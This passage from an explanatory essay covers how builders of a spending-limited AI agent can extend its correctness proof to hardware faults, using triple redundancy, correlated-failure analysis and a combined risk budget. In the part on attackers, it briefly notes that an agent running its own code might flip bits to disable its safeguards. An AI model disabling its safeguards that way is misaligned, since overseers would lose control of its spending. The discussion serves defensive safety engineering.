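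The builders also need a fault model, a precise statement of which hardware errors, and how many, the proof allows for. They add one more kind of step to the state machine, which flips any bit in memory. They have to limit how often it can happen, because enough flips could turn the memory into anything. Suppose the agent repairs its memory at regular intervals, and let $N_j$ be the number of flips in interval $j$. The theorem then becomes

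$$(\forall j:\;N_j\le 1)\;\Rightarrow\;\forall t:\;p_t\le 10.$$

The original agent doesn't satisfy this, so its builders have to change it. One solution is to keep three copies of the state, use the value that at least two of them share, and overwrite all three with that value at the end of each interval.

The proof uses the invariant that at least two copies always match what perfect hardware would hold, and that all three match at the start of each interval. A flip damages at most one copy, so the majority value stays correct. The agent's ordinary steps use that value, so by the earlier proof they stay within the limit. The repair then restores the damaged copy before another flip can occur.

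Keeping three copies of only $u$ would not be enough. If $u$ is 9, the proposed cost is 3, and the approval flag flips from false to true, the agent will pay and $u$ will reach 12. The builders also have to protect the proposed cost and the flag.

Real faults often change more than one bit. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, and fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events changed only one bit. The same proof works even if a fault changes every bit of one copy. The builders can therefore assume that faults damage at most one copy in each interval, which is a weaker assumption than a limit of one changed bit and more likely to be true.

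Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of damage per interval, and call this chance $q$. The vote can fail only if at least two copies suffer damage in the same interval. If the copies fail independently, the probability is

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3\;\approx\;3q^2\;=\;3\times10^{-12}.$$

Over a billion intervals, this adds up to about 0.3%. With a single copy, the firm should expect about a thousand errors in that time.

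Most of the improvement depends on the repairs. If the agent never repaired its copies, each would have a 63% chance of damage after a million intervals. The chance that at least two were damaged would be about 69%, so voting would be slightly worse than using one copy.

### Why the copies may fail together

The calculation multiplies $q$ by $q$, which is correct only if damage to one copy doesn't make damage to another more likely. Suppose one in a thousand errors in a copy has a cause that also damages the others. The vote then fails about once in a billion intervals from shared causes alone. Over a billion intervals, the chance of at least one failure is 63% instead of 0.3%.

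The measurements from data centres suggest that copies running on the same chip often fail for the same reason. Core 59 returned the same wrong answer every time, so three calculations on it would have agreed on that answer. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from GPUs with lasting faults, not from passing events such as cosmic rays. Zheng and colleagues found that many errors depend on the type of calculation and the numbers used, and three copies of a program use the same numbers.

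It helps to run the copies on different chips. ByteDance does something similar to find faulty GPUs. It runs the same training steps on separate groups of GPUs and compares the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy chips always produce identical results, which required software changes that had almost no effect on training speed.

Separate chips can still share a design error, as Pentiums with the division bug did, and separate copies of a program can share a compiler bug. Using different designs and compilers would reduce these shared errors.

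Attackers are harder to allow for, because they choose which bits to damage. Standard ECC also relies on a fault model, since it corrects only one flipped bit in a block of memory and detects only two. *GPUThor* defeated it by causing more flips than that. Someone who can damage one of the agent's copies at will can probably damage a second before the next repair, so the probability $3q^2$ does not measure this risk.

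The builders can instead try to prove that no untrusted program can reach the relevant memory, or run the agent on a machine that runs nothing else. If the agent can write and run its own code, the builders should treat that code as untrusted too, because an agent that could flip bits in the memory holding its safeguards might be able to disable them.

### Adding up all the risks

Hardware is only one source of risk, because the guarantee also depends on the specification, the checker and the model. If nothing is wrong with any of them, the agent stays within its limit, so

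$$\Pr(\text{overspending})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{wrong specification})+\Pr(\text{false proof})+\Pr(\text{wrong model})+\Pr(\text{hardware outside the fault model}).$$

This bound holds whether or not the risks are independent. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from measurements:

| What could be wrong | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| The specification doesn't say what the firm meant | 1% |
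| The checker accepted a false proof, or its theory is inconsistent | 0.01% |
| The model omits something, such as the bank charging twice | 0.5% |
| The hardware errs in ways the fault model excludes | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **1.81%** |

With five copies, the vote would fail only if at least three were damaged in the same interval. The calculated hardware risk would drop from 0.3% to about one in 100 million. But the total risk would still be about 1.51%, so the firm would do better to spend its effort on the specification.

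This matters much more for Friendliness. Yudkowsky hoped for roughly 90% confidence that the invariant matched what people intended. If that leaves a 10% chance of a wrong specification, the total risk is at least 10% even with perfect hardware.

Yudkowsky thought engineers could handle hardware errors quantitatively. As a model he cited Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which describes a molecular logic unit with a calculated failure probability of $10^{-64}$. A number that small mostly reflects the assumptions behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe that an argument arrives at, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $d$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is

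$$(1-f)\,r+f\,d.$$

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only $r$. If $f$ and $d$ are each one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The chance that the report is seriously flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Not every serious flaw leads to a retraction.

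One of their examples is a safety report for a particle collider in New York. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The report had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. At a conference, another physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

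As the New York example shows, an argument can be flawed and its conclusion still true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many such cases from mathematics and quotes an editor's remark that most new results are true, although perhaps half the proofs are wrong. This is some reassurance about errors in a proof, but much less about errors in the specification or model. Mathematicians usually have good reasons to believe a theorem before they prove it, but a firm that forgot about the helper program has no such reason to think its spending is under control.

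Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Computer-checked proof greatly reduces errors in the calculations, but it doesn't prevent errors in the model. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight.

The same problem affects the five-copy agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have overlooked a shared cause of failure, and a 10% chance that such a cause would lead to overspending. This alone adds a risk of one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the calculated hardware risk. Adding a sixth or seventh copy wouldn't reduce this added risk.

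Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument against smaller, more common events that it also predicts. With three copies, the firm can record each time the vote overrules one of them. If the calculation is right, this should happen about 3,000 times in a billion intervals, and two copies should almost never be damaged in the same interval. If that happened even once in the first month, it would be strong evidence that the copies aren't independent.

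They also recommend adding an argument that doesn't depend on the first. The firm could ask its bank to refuse any payment that takes the total past 1,000 dollars. The bank's computers can fail too, but they use different memory and software, and they would stop the agent even if its builders had written the wrong specification.
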